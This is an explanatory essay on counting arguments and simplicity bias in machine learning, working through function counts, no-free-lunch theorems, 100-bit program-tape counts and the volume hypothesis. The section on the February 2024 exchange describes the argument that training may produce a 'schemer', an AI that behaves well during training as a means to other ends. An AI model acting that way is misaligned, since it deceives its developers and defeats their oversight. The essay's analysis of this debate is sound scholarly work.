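# Counting arguments for simplicity bias in finite and infinite hypothesis spaces

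## The dispute over lines and lookup tables

A counting argument is an inference from how many solutions of a certain kind exist to how likely a learner is to end up with one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on an online forum, gives the general form: if something comes out of a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, it is much more likely to be an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. For example, nearly all lottery tickets lose, so whoever buys one should expect to lose. The same form of argument has been applied to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. It once supported the prediction, which has fared badly, that a network with more parameters than training examples will memorise the examples and fail on anything new.

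Suppose a learner, meaning any procedure that takes in examples and returns a rule, receives a handful of points that all lie on a straight line. The rule must give an output for every input, including inputs that were not among the examples. Most people would expect the learner to return the line, and learners in practice often do. But many other rules pass through the same points and then drop to zero, repeat themselves, or jump about with no pattern. If the line is one candidate among a vast number, and nearly all the others give wrong outputs away from the training points, it seems that the learner should almost never find the line.

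The problem also arises beyond lines. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of why neural networks predict as well as they do, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that for any training data, many rules fit the data perfectly but disagree about new cases. Real networks can also learn the rules that memorise. Sterkenburg and his co-authors describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a standard image collection with random ones. This left no pattern to learn, but popular networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks did well on images from outside the training set. So these networks memorise when nothing else will fit the data, but they tend to pick up a pattern when there is one.

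### An example with sixteen inputs

In a small example, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15. Each can be written in four bits (binary digits), for example 0101 for 5 and 1111 for 15. The learner sees outputs only for inputs 0 to 7. Each output equals its input, so all eight training points lie on the line y = x. Here are four of the rules that fit these points.

| Rule | Outputs for 0–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
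|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | same as input | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Wrap-around | same as input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Zeros | same as input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jumble | same as input | 3 | 14 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

In the standard vocabulary, which Sterkenburg and colleagues set out, a rule's empirical error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case wrong. All four rules have an empirical error of zero, but their true risks differ. If the correct rule is y = x and all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the line has a true risk of 0, the wrap-around and the zeros each have 1/2, and the jumble has 7/16, because it happens to get the input 11 right.

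These figures depend on which rule is correct. If the data had come from a process that starts again at 0 after every eighth input, the eight training points would be the same, but the wrap-around would be perfect and the line would be wrong half the time. A counting argument predicts which row a learner will return, but whether that row is correct depends on the process that generated the data.

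The example is also harder than the textbook setting in one respect. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning works, assumes that training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same source. In the example, every unseen input lies beyond the range of the training points, so the learner has to extend the line, not just fill gaps in it. The same number of rules would fit the training points wherever the eight missing inputs fell.

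### The vocabulary

A *hypothesis space* is the set of candidate solutions that a learner could end with. If the learner may return only straight lines, the space contains y = x but not the jumble, and two training points are enough to determine the line. If it may return any assignment of outputs to inputs, the space contains all four rows of the table, and the eight points don't determine which one to choose. For a neural network, the space contains whatever some setting of its parameters can compute. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the training procedure may reach only part of that space. The networks in the random-label experiment did reach memorising rules, so the problem can't be solved simply by supposing that training cannot reach them.

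A *function* assigns an output to every input, regardless of how anyone computes it. Each row of the table is a function. A *description* is one way of writing a function down, either as a program or as a full setting of a model's parameters. The instructions "return x" and "add 1 to x, subtract 1, return the result" are two descriptions of the same function, the line. A list of sixteen entries that pairs 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on up to 15 is a third, longer description of it.

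*Memorisation* means storing the training answers in a lookup table and giving outputs unrelated to the pattern on unseen inputs. The jumble is a clear case. The wrap-around disagrees with the line at every unseen input, but it is not memorisation because it follows a rule of its own. The zeros are harder to classify. A program might produce that row by storing eight answers and returning 0 for any other input, which sounds like memorisation, or by copying every input below 8 and returning 0 for the rest, which sounds more like a rule. Both programs compute the same function. The candidates therefore do not divide neatly into the line and lookup tables, and a count that compares only those two leaves some out.

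A *measure* is a rule that gives each set of hypotheses a weight. In a finite space, one can give every member the same weight, and comparing sets by weight is then the same as comparing them by count. In an infinite space, "more" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, and different measures can give the same set different shares of the weight. For example, among the lines through the origin with slopes between 0 and 1, those with slopes below 1/2 receive half the weight if it is spread evenly over slopes. If it is spread evenly over angles, they receive about 59 per cent, because a slope of 1/2 corresponds to an angle of about 26.6 degrees out of 45.

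A *simplicity bias* is a tendency to give more weight to functions that have short descriptions. In most programming languages "return x" is very short, while a program for the jumble has to encode its last eight outputs, so a learner with a simplicity bias favours the line. Such a bias need not exclude any function. *Spectral methods* (2026), an article on machine learning and quantum computers, describes a "soft" bias, an idea it takes from a researcher named Wilson. Under a soft bias, the hypothesis space stays large and the learner merely prefers the simpler of the solutions that fit. It can still return the jumble, or something like it, if the data rule out everything simpler. That would at least be consistent with what the networks did with random labels.

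But a description is short only relative to a language. Someone could design a programming language in which a single letter stands for the jumble and y = x takes a page. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that description length depends on the encoding, and that no fact about which functions are simple holds under every encoding. They also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function, by any measure, to success on new cases. So even proving that a learner has a simplicity bias would not explain why the bias helps on new cases.

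### What a count leaves open

Anyone who argues that the learner will memorise because there are more lookup tables has to settle three things, but people often settle one and assume the other two.

The dispute is partly about whether to count functions or programs. In a count of functions, y = x and each of its rivals get one entry apiece. Counting programs requires finding out how many compute y = x and how many compute each rival, and there's no reason to assume in advance that this count will favour the same side as the count of functions.

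Another point of dispute is how much weight each counted unit carries. Giving every function equal weight is a different assumption from giving every setting of a network's parameters equal weight, and the two can lead to different predictions. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report that a recurring theme of recent work is that modern networks do not behave as if they picked a function uniformly at random. Common ways of building and initialising a network skew the distribution sharply towards simple functions. A person can therefore accept that the jumbles far outnumber the line and still deny that they carry more weight.

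A learner may or may not choose solutions in proportion to their weights. One procedure that does, which Pakman and colleagues discuss under the name "Guess and Check", draws parameter settings at random until one fits all the training points. It selects each kind of solution exactly as often as the weights dictate, but the computation required grows so quickly with the number of training examples that it is feasible only for very small data sets. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from some setting of the parameters and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. Nothing in this method guarantees that SGD will reach each kind of solution in proportion to how common it is.

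The *volume* of a kind of solution is the share of parameter space, under a stated measure, that yields it. According to the *volume hypothesis*, trained networks generalise (do well on new cases) because generalising solutions fill most of the volume that fits the training data. The hypothesis is testable, and Pakman and his co-authors began from two earlier sets of experiments with opposite results. Until such tests give a clear result, even a correct count with agreed weights would not by itself justify a prediction about SGD.

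### The exchange of February 2024

The line and the lookup table entered the current debate through an argument about AI systems that might deceive their makers. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed the argument in a report on "scheming". A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training as a means to other ends. According to the argument, a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. On 27 February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope posted *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that set out to discredit this reasoning altogether.

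Belrose and Pope argued mainly by parody. In the parody, networks that generalise must implement fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit (fit the training data and fail elsewhere) can do almost anything on unseen inputs. There are thus "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to find one. Belrose and Pope considered this conclusion plainly false, since trained networks generally do learn patterns that carry over to new data, and they supported the point with figures from a network trained on four-digit addition. They held that the two arguments have the same structure and that the parody's premises are, if anything, stronger, so if the parody fails, the original should too. They blamed the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours one over another.

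Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher and a defender of some counting arguments about deception, replied in the comments. He agreed that the parody's conclusion is false, but argued that the parody mishandles the mathematics of counting and so is no evidence against counting arguments that handle it properly. He also wrote that counting functions does not work and that he had never believed in doing so. To locate the mistake, he set an exercise using the *universal prior*, the weighting of outputs that results from feeding random bits to a universal computer (a machine that can run any program). The exercise is to find the faulty step in the following argument.

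1. Some finite set of data points lies along a line. Apply a reasonable universal prior to these data, and compare two outcomes: the learner acquires the line, or it memorises the points one by one.
2. The line has just one implementation.
3. A memoriser may behave in any way whatever on inputs outside the data.
4. Memorisation therefore has more implementations than the line has, and so it receives more total measure.
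5. Hence the learner will memorise the points.

Steps 2 and 3 are claims about what there is to count. Step 4 moves from a count to a weight, and step 5 from a weight to a prediction about a learner. In the sixteen-input example, step 2 concerns the top row of the table and step 3 concerns all the possible ways to fill the last eight columns. Hubinger thought exactly one step was wrong, but a different one from the step the essay's reasoning would fault.

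The exercise did not settle the dispute. In the same discussion, one of the essay's two authors questioned whether reasoning about universal computers has any bearing on neural networks. If it has none, the exercise is irrelevant even if Hubinger's solution is correct. Another participant objected to steps 2, 3 and 4, and maybe to step 1.

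## Counting functions

In the sixteen-input example, a function assigns one of sixteen numbers to each input, so there are 16^16 = 2^64 functions, or about 1.8 × 10^19. The training points fix the values at eight inputs and leave the other eight open, so 16^8 = 2^32 functions (about 4.3 billion) fit the data, including the line.

If a learner is equally likely to return any function that fits, its chance of returning the line is 2^-32. A function that differs from the line at only one unseen input would be nearly as good, but the learner would rarely succeed even by a looser standard. Of the functions that fit, 15^8, or about 60 per cent, disagree with the line at all eight unseen inputs, and fewer than one in a thousand agree with it at four or more. The average accuracy on unseen inputs is 1 in 16, the same as guessing uniformly at random.

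### Why the training points do not help

For any output v, exactly 16^7 of the fitting functions give v at input 8, because the other seven cells remain free. Each output therefore has probability 16^7/16^8 = 1/16. Before the learner saw any data, the probability was 16^15/16^16, which is also 1/16, so seeing eight points in a perfect row has not changed it. More points would not help either. After fifteen outputs, sixteen functions still fit, one for each possible value of the last output.

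Giving every function equal weight is the same as drawing each output independently and uniformly, since both give each function a probability of (1/16)^16. Anyone who weights functions equally has therefore already assumed that seen outputs carry no information about unseen ones, and this assumption prevents generalisation whatever the pattern in the data.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) traces this point to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws do not affect what to expect from future ones. It also cites the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who objected in 1950 that such a weighting amounts to never letting experience influence expectations.

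### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, from the 1990s, rest on the same independence. In the simplest version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give, each input in a finite set has one of two labels. The true labelling is drawn uniformly from all possible labellings, and the learner sees the labels of some inputs, but not all. The learner's error is the share of the remaining inputs that it labels wrongly. Every learning algorithm then has an expected error of exactly 1/2.

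Their example is a bowl of oatmeal, which may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. After a learner has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the last two remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. With sixteen possible outputs, as in the line example, the expected error is 15/16.

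But the theorem spreads equal weight over the possible truths, while the counting argument spreads it over what the learner might return. A single formula for the line example covers both cases. Let P(h) be the probability that the learner returns function h after seeing the data, Q(f) the probability that f is the true function given the same data, and a(h, f) the share of unseen inputs on which h and f agree. Then

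expected accuracy = Σ P(h) Q(f) a(h, f),

where the sum runs over all pairs of functions that fit the data. If P is uniform, the result is 1/16 whatever Q may be. If Q is uniform, the result is 1/16 whatever P may be. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general result as an inner product of two vectors, so that success depends on how well the learner is "aligned" with the real world.

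The theorem therefore places no constraint on P. A learner that always returned the line would satisfy it, because its successes when the line is the true function would be offset by its failures on all the other functions. The counting argument requires a claim about P, which the no-free-lunch theorems do not provide.

There is also little reason to believe that Q is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 reply by Rao and colleagues, who described a uniform distribution over labellings as the definition of a random universe in which nobody can learn. Wolpert defended the uniform case as the average one, arguing that all the possible distributions over truths, taken together, favour one algorithm as often as another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the problem up a level, since averaging over distributions requires weighting them, and that weighting needs a justification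 too.

A weaker result holds without any assumption about how the true function is chosen. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, proves a version of it using the uniform distribution as an intermediate step. In the line example, if a learner's error on unseen inputs averages 15/16 over all the possible true functions that fit the data, then its error is at least 15/16 for at least one of them. A learner that always returns that function would make no errors when it is the true one. So no learner that works from data alone succeeds on every problem that some learner can solve, and each must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others.

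Unequal weights alone, however, do not make learning possible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that under some non-uniform distributions every algorithm still does equally well. In the line example, one such distribution gives equal weight to the 2^32 functions that match the line on inputs 0 to 7 and no weight to any other function. This is far from uniform over all 2^64 functions, but the outputs at inputs 8 to 15 are still independent of everything else, and every learner still scores 1 in 16 on them. Learning is possible only if the weights link unseen outputs to seen ones.

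### Four-digit addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope counted the possible functions for a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with more than 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit it perfectly. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the proportion of these that get more than half of the unseen problems right, but it was too small for standard high-precision software.

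The proportion can be bounded by hand. Let N be the number of unseen pairs. There are fewer than 2^N ways to choose half of them, and a randomly chosen fitting function is right on every pair in a given half with probability 19,999^(-N/2). The proportion is therefore below 2^N × 19,999^(-N/2), which is less than 1 in 10^184,000,000. If training returned each fitting function with equal probability, networks would essentially never learn addition.

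The runs come from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a study of how performance changes as networks get more data or computation. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on between 144 and 1,008 addition problems, and averaged over more than a thousand runs at each size. Under equal weighting, performance on unseen problems should stay at chance across this range, because the problems in the training set give no information about the rest. Instead, performance improved with more data, and the improvement became steeper at around 415 problems.

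For runs with 992 problems, Caballero and colleagues plotted test cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Cross-entropy doesn't measure the share of sums the network got right, so it is less direct evidence of generalisation than accuracy would be. But we can reject equal weighting without knowing the accuracy, because additional examples helped with problems outside the training set.

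A defender of the counting argument might reply that this count covers the wrong hypothesis space. Belrose and Pope note that writing down one of these functions in full takes about 179 megabytes. The network has roughly 200,000 parameters, going by the dimensions Caballero and colleagues list, and at 32 bits each these take up less than one megabyte. The network can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the functions counted. A fairer version of the argument would give equal weight to each function the network can compute. If hardly any of those were bad, good generalisation would be no surprise.

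### The poisoned networks

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) looked for bad functions that a network can compute. Unlike the random-label experiment, theirs required networks to fit the *correct* training labels and still fail on new cases. Belrose and Pope refer to this work by the name of one coauthor, Tom Goldstein.

They "poisoned" the loss, the quantity that training reduces. An ordinary loss penalises a network for giving the correct label of a training example a low probability. They added a term that penalises the network for giving the correct labels of a second set of examples, drawn from the same source, a high probability. With enough parameters, the network learned to be right about the training set and wrong about other data of the same kind.

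One test used two classes of points wound around each other in a spiral, known as a swiss roll. Huang and colleagues trained a network with ordinary SGD and started poisoned searches from points along its path. Every search found a bad solution close by, with near-perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53 per cent on test data, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary SGD passed all of these solutions and ended with 98.5 per cent test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, a larger network reached 97.1 per cent test accuracy with ordinary training and 28.2 per cent with poisoned training. Both versions started from the same initial parameters and fitted the training set perfectly.

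So the network's hypothesis space contains bad solutions, and ordinary training could in principle end in one. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, produced poisoned solutions for two more image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Limits on what the network can represent therefore don't explain why training avoids such solutions.

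The experiments used a poisoned loss to search for bad solutions and found one near every stopping point. They did not count these solutions, so they do not show that bad functions outnumber good ones among those a network can compute.

Huang and colleagues also used SGD to train two models on CIFAR-10, a neural network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 parameters that took pixel values and products of pixel values as inputs. Both fitted all 50,000 training images, but the network classified 92 per cent of the test images correctly and the linear model only 49 per cent. Neither SGD nor having more parameters than examples therefore guarantees good generalisation, and at least part of the difference in test accuracy must come from how each model turns parameters into functions.

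Huang and colleagues' own explanation is in effect the volume hypothesis. For the house numbers, they estimated that the low-loss region around a good solution is at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than that around a bad one. Fan and colleagues also found that poisoned solutions usually occupy less volume, with a minor exception for some CIFAR-10 runs with little poison.

### Infinite function spaces

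When inputs and outputs are real numbers, counting gives no answer. Infinitely many functions pass through eight given points on the line y = x. Of these, infinitely many also pass through (8, 8) and infinitely many do not. The two sets have the same cardinality, so comparing them requires a measure.

There is no uniform probability distribution over even a single real-valued output, because every interval of length one would need the same weight, and infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. If outputs are restricted to the range from 0 to 15, the output at each input can be drawn independently and uniformly from that range, just as in the finite case. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, point out that a classical theorem of Kolmogorov guarantees that such random functions exist. They study search algorithms, which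 choose where to evaluate an unknown function, but the same construction applies to learning from training data. The output at an unseen input then has the same distribution whatever the training data.

But functions drawn in this way are too irregular for most purposes. Calculating a learner's average error over a continuum of inputs requires integration, and only measurable functions can be integrated. Roughly, a function is measurable if the set of inputs on which its output falls in a given range has a well-defined length. Alabert and colleagues prove that if a random function is measurable and its outputs are independent, then its output at almost every input is not random.

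The main step of the proof shows that independent fluctuations cancel completely when integrated over a continuum. Suppose the random output f(s) at input s is bounded and has mean zero, and let g(t) be the integral of f from 0 to t. The expected value of g(t)² is then the double integral of E[f(s)f(r)] over all pairs of inputs s and r up to t. Outputs at different inputs are independent, so E[f(s)f(r)] is zero unless s = r. The pairs with s = r lie on a diagonal, which has no area, so they contribute nothing to the integral. Hence g(t) is zero with probability one for every t, which is only possible if f is zero at almost every input.

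*Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) reaches a related conclusion by rearranging inputs. A no-free-lunch theorem for search holds over a set of functions exactly when rearranging the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. If such a set contains only measurable functions on an interval, each of them must be constant almost everywhere. Vose regards measurability as an artificial restriction, because the theorem holds on any domain without it. That may be fair to the theorem, but predicting a learner's average error requires measurability.

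One might instead allow only continuous functions and ask for a weaker kind of uniformity, in which adding the same fixed function to every member of a set leaves the set's weight unchanged. This fails too. Measure the distance between two continuous functions on an interval by the largest gap between them. A ball, meaning all functions within some distance of a given one, then contains infinitely many smaller balls of equal size that do not overlap. The smaller balls must all have the same weight, so if the large ball has finite weight, each of them has weight zero. Countably many such balls cover the whole space, which therefore has weight zero as well. (A family with finitely many coefficients, such as the polynomials of a fixed degree, escapes this argument.)

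A usable measure on functions must therefore favour some over others. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. To define one, we must specify how strongly the outputs at each pair of inputs are correlated. Suppose that outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and that the correlation at distance d is exp(−d²/32). If the only observation is an output of 7 at input 7, the expected output at input 8 is about 6.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. At input 15, the expected output is about 0.9, and the standard deviation is back up to 9.9.

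Under this measure, data inform predictions only near the observed inputs, because the measure favours smooth functions rather than straight ones. If the covariance of the outputs at x and x′ is proportional to the product xx′, every function drawn is a straight line through the origin, and the same single observation determines it everywhere. If outputs at different inputs are uncorrelated, they are independent, and an observation at one input doesn't help predict the output at any other. The prediction therefore depends on the preference someone expressed in choosing the correlations.

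The function count is correct, since nearly all the functions that fit the training points in the finite example are wrong on the other points. The false premise is that a real learner is equally likely to learn each of these functions. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does nothing like sampling uniformly from the functions that fit, and the evidence supports them. Their further conclusion, that indifference reasoning is unsound in general, does not follow from the addition runs or the poisoned networks. A learner could be indifferent between programs or parameter settings and still heavily favour some functions, because many more programs or settings may compute one function than another.

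## Counting programs of a fixed length

Hubinger answers his own exercise by rejecting step 2, because there are a great many ways to implement a line. Different programs compute y = x by different routes, and anyone can pad the shortest one with comments or other bits that do not change what it computes. He accepts step 4, the move from more implementations to more weight, which he thought *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* would reject. He considers this inference valid as long as the count includes every implementation, including those with useless bits.

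Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of the essay, replied that the disagreement was smaller than it looked. According to Turner, the draft said that the arguments about memorisation and scheming both wrongly count functions instead of parameterisations, which are full settings of a network's parameters. Many parameterisations compute the same function, just as many programs do. Turner added that Belrose and Pope agreed that step 2 is false. Hubinger, who also rejected counting functions, said he would be much happier with the version Turner described.

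So neither side was defending step 2. But correcting it does not by itself reverse the conclusion, because one can also pad a memorising program. Whether padding favours the line depends on how much room each kind of program leaves for padding.

### A count on 100-bit tapes

Suppose a simple computer takes its program from a tape of exactly 100 bits. It reads from the left until it has a complete program, ignores the remaining bits, and runs the program on any input from 0 to 15. All 2^100 possible tapes have equal weight. The program lengths below are invented for this example.

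The program for the line takes up 20 bits. The other 80 bits can take any value, so 2^80 tapes hold this program.

A lookup table starts with a 10-bit header, which makes the computer read what follows as a table. Sixteen 4-bit entries follow, one for each input, for a total of 74 bits. To fit the eight training points, the entries for inputs 0 to 7 must hold the right outputs, which fixes 32 bits, or 42 with the header. The other 58 bits of the tape can take any value, so 2^58 tapes hold a lookup table that fits the data.

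| Kind of program | Fixed bits | Free bits that set outputs for 8–15 | Bits the computer never reads | Tapes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 20 | 0 | 80 | 2^80 |
| Lookup table | 42 | 32 | 26 | 2^58 |

Tapes that encode the line outnumber tapes that encode a lookup table by a factor of 2^22, or about 4.2 million. If no other kind of program fits the data, drawing tapes at random until one fits would take about a million draws on average. About one such search in 4.2 million would end with a lookup table.

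It is still true, as in step 3 of the exercise, that a memoriser may do anything on inputs outside the data. There are 2^32 ways to fill the last eight entries of the table, one for each function that fits the data. But 2^58 already includes this factor, since it is 2^32 times the 2^26 ways to fill the unread bits. Multiplying by 2^32 again would count those choices twice.

The line has no freedom on unseen inputs, but it has 80 bits that the computer never reads. A free bit doubles the number of tapes whether it sets an output or does nothing, so the comparison depends only on the number of fixed bits. If a kind of solution has k fixed bits, then 2^(L−k) tapes of length L contain it.

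We can also sort the tapes by function. Each of the 2^32 functions that fit the data has 2^26 tapes that write it out as a table. The line y = x is one of these functions, so its total is 2^80 + 2^26 tapes, about 2^54 times as many as any other function has. It still has about 2^22 times as many tapes as all the other functions combined.

Training points now carry information about unseen inputs, which they could not do when every function had equal weight. Before the learner sees any data, 2^90 tapes hold a lookup table and 2^80 hold the line. Among these tapes, the probability of the output 8 at input 8 is about 0.063, barely above 1/16. After the learner sees the line's outputs at inputs 0 to 7, that probability is above 0.999999. The same 20 bits produce the line's outputs at every input, so evidence for the line at those eight inputs is also evidence about input 8.

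### More or fewer training points

With m training points, the lookup table has 10 + 4m fixed bits, while the line always has 20. The ratio of line tapes to table tapes is therefore 2^(4m−10).

| Training points | Fixed bits in the table | Which kind has more tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Tables, by 1,024 to 1 |
| 1 | 14 | Tables, by 64 to 1 |
| 2 | 18 | Tables, by 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 22 | The line, by 4 to 1 |
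| 4 | 26 | The line, by 64 to 1 |
| 8 | 42 | The line, by 2^22 to 1 |

So for one or two points, the conclusion that Hubinger asks readers to refute is correct given these program lengths. He specifies only "finitely many points", but his answer also requires enough points that storing their outputs takes more space than stating the rule. This is hardly a defect in the count, since a learner that has seen only 0 go to 0 and 1 go to 1 has little reason to believe the rule is a line.

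Each new point on the line eliminates none of the line tapes but fifteen sixteenths of the remaining table tapes, because only one value in sixteen is right for the new entry. In terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 for the tables, and each point multiplies the odds by 16 in favour of the line. Eight points multiply them by 2^32, which makes the odds 2^22 to 1 for the line.

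If the rule takes r bits to write, the header h bits and each output b bits, the two kinds of program are equally numerous at (r − h)/b training points, which is 2.5 in the example. On a computer where the shortest program for y = x took 60 bits, the tables would be more numerous until the thirteenth point, and at eight points they would outnumber the programs that use the rule by a factor of 2^18. So whether programs for the line outnumber the tables at eight points depends on the choice of computer as well as on the padding.

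The same count predicts memorisation when the data have no pattern. If the training outputs look like the jumble, neither the line nor any other short program fits them. Nearly all the remaining tapes are then the 2^58 that hold a suitable table. This at least matches the behaviour of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on correct and then on random labels.

### Longer and shorter tapes

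The ratio does not depend on tape length, as long as the tape has room for the lookup table, which takes 74 bits. Of the 1,000-bit tapes, 2^980 encode the line and 2^958 encode lookup tables, so the line's count is still larger by a factor of 2^22. Tapes of 20 to 73 bits can hold the line's program but not the table, and shorter tapes can hold neither.

A tight limit on capacity can therefore rule out memorisation, but removing the limit does little harm. No tape shorter than 74 bits can encode a table. At 74 bits, there is about one tape that encodes a table for every 4.2 million that encode the line, and the tables' share doesn't grow at longer lengths.

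Counting functions instead of programs gives a different prediction for larger models. Belrose and Pope pointed out that larger networks can express more functions, most of which do badly on new data, so the argument for overfitting predicts that larger networks generalise worse. They wrote that wider networks in fact usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if the initial parameters and training step sizes are scaled to the width. The tape count predicts no change, which is consistent with "never worse" but doesn't explain the improvement. One participant in the discussion suggested that a larger network can also run algorithms that need more computation, so training searches a larger set for the simplest solution. The tape example cannot show this effect because it doesn't limit running time.

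Fixed tapes are also relevant to an exchange between Hubinger and one of the essay's authors. The author objected that training does not search over programs of varying lengths, because a network's structure, size and running time stay the same throughout. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. The author asked for an example. The 100-bit count can serve as one, since every tape has the same length and the solutions differ only in how much of the tape they need. It does not answer the more basic objection that a network's parameters are not the bits of a program.

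Another participant made the same argument by treating a network with one megabyte of memory as a one-megabyte Python file, which the participant admitted was somewhat simplified. If a lookup table for the training data takes up half a megabyte, the other half can hold anything, which gives 2^4,000,000 possible files. If a simple algorithm takes up one kilobyte, the remaining 999 kilobytes can hold gibberish comments, which gives 2^7,992,000 possible files. Files with the algorithm therefore outnumber files with the lookup table by a factor of 2^3,992,000.

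These figures assume that any string of bits is a valid Python comment, which is not quite true. For example, a line break ends a comment, and the text after it may cause an error. But even if the spare bytes could hold only the 95 printable ASCII characters, each would contribute about 6.6 bits instead of 8, and the algorithm would still have roughly 2^3,280,000 times as many programs.

### Memorisers that are simple elsewhere

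Belrose and Pope also parodied the argument that AI systems will scheme because schemers can have simpler goals. In the parody, a network that overfits can compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant, while a network that generalises has to do something complex there. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, so SGD will prefer it. They considered this about as plausible as the original argument and rejected both.

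Such a program must store the eight training answers on its tape and then return one constant for all other inputs. Suppose it has a 10-bit header, eight 4-bit entries and 4 bits for the constant. If any constant will do, those last 4 bits are free. The program then has 42 fixed bits, as many as the full table, so the same number of tapes fit, 2^58. If the constant has to be 0, the program has 46 fixed bits and 2^54 tapes fit.

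Being simple outside the training set doesn't reduce the number of fixed bits here, because the full table has no bits fixed for the outputs there. Its training entries still have to be right. One commenter on the essay drew a similar distinction between how many parameters it takes to specify a function in the abstract and how many of a network's parameters are fixed. Another replied that overfitting uses up more parameters and should therefore occupy a smaller region of parameter space.

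The parody is right that, among the functions a memoriser might compute, the count favours those that are simple on unseen inputs, since the row of zeros has about 2^54 tapes and the jumble has 2^26. But this does not give any of them more tapes than the line.

A more serious rival computes the training answers instead of storing them. Carlsmith, replying to the parody, wrote that it seemed "pretty non-simple" to fit the training data and then switch to a very different function. A program could do this by returning x if x is below 8 and otherwise taking its output from a list of eight entries. It needs the 20 bits of the line program and some more for the condition, say 8. The entries can take any value, so they add no fixed bits. With 28 bits fixed, the rival has 2^72 tapes, and the line program has only 256 times as many.

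This rival program has 16,384 times as many tapes as the lookup table, yet it is just as bad on unseen inputs. Its length stays the same however many training points the learner sees below 8, whereas the lookup table needs 4 more bits for each new point. The factor of 2^22 is therefore correct for lookup tables, but the line's lead over bad solutions in general is much smaller. The wrap-around, whose outputs are not arbitrary, also competes with the line. If a program for it needs 24 bits, it has 2^76 tapes, one-sixteenth as many as the line.

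The participant who proposed the Python file had noticed the problem, and wrote that there is no strong counting argument against nonsense on the test cases if a simple boundary separates them from the training cases. A program that behaves sensibly only in training needs some code to recognise training cases, and that code can be long when test cases look much like training cases.

In the sixteen-input example, a program needs very few bits to recognize the training inputs, because they are exactly those whose first bit is 0. If the eight training inputs were scattered without any pattern, a program could instead carry one extra bit for each input, which determines whether the line is applied there. These bits must have the right value at all eight training inputs and are free elsewhere. Each training point therefore fixes one bit, and with a thousand training points this rival would be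 outnumbered by a factor of at least 2^1,000. Getting only one unseen input wrong takes fewer fixed bits, since the program has to name just that exception. The count thus gives isolated errors much more weight than nonsense on a large share of new cases.

### When padding is impossible

The line's advantage requires bits that can change without changing the function. If a computer reads a 64-bit tape as sixteen 4-bit outputs, with no header, then changing any bit changes an output, so each function has exactly one tape. Of the 2^32 tapes that fit the training points, one computes the line. Counting programs is then the same as counting functions, and the line has no advantage over the other functions that fit.

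The bias can also disappear on a computer that has a short program for the line. Suppose the 100-bit machine accepted only tapes whose unread bits were all 0. The 20-bit program would then have one tape instead of 2^80, while the lookup tables would have 2^32. A short program therefore gets extra weight only if the computer accepts many ways of filling the rest of the tape. The computer can also read those extra bits without changing the function, for example if they encode instructions that cancel out.

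Whether programs that differ only in their comments should be counted separately depends on the process that picks the solution. If someone fills the tape by tossing a coin 100 times, two tapes with different comments are different outcomes, so a program with 2^80 possible comments should be counted 2^80 times. If someone instead picks a function from a list in which each function appears once, the comments are irrelevant.

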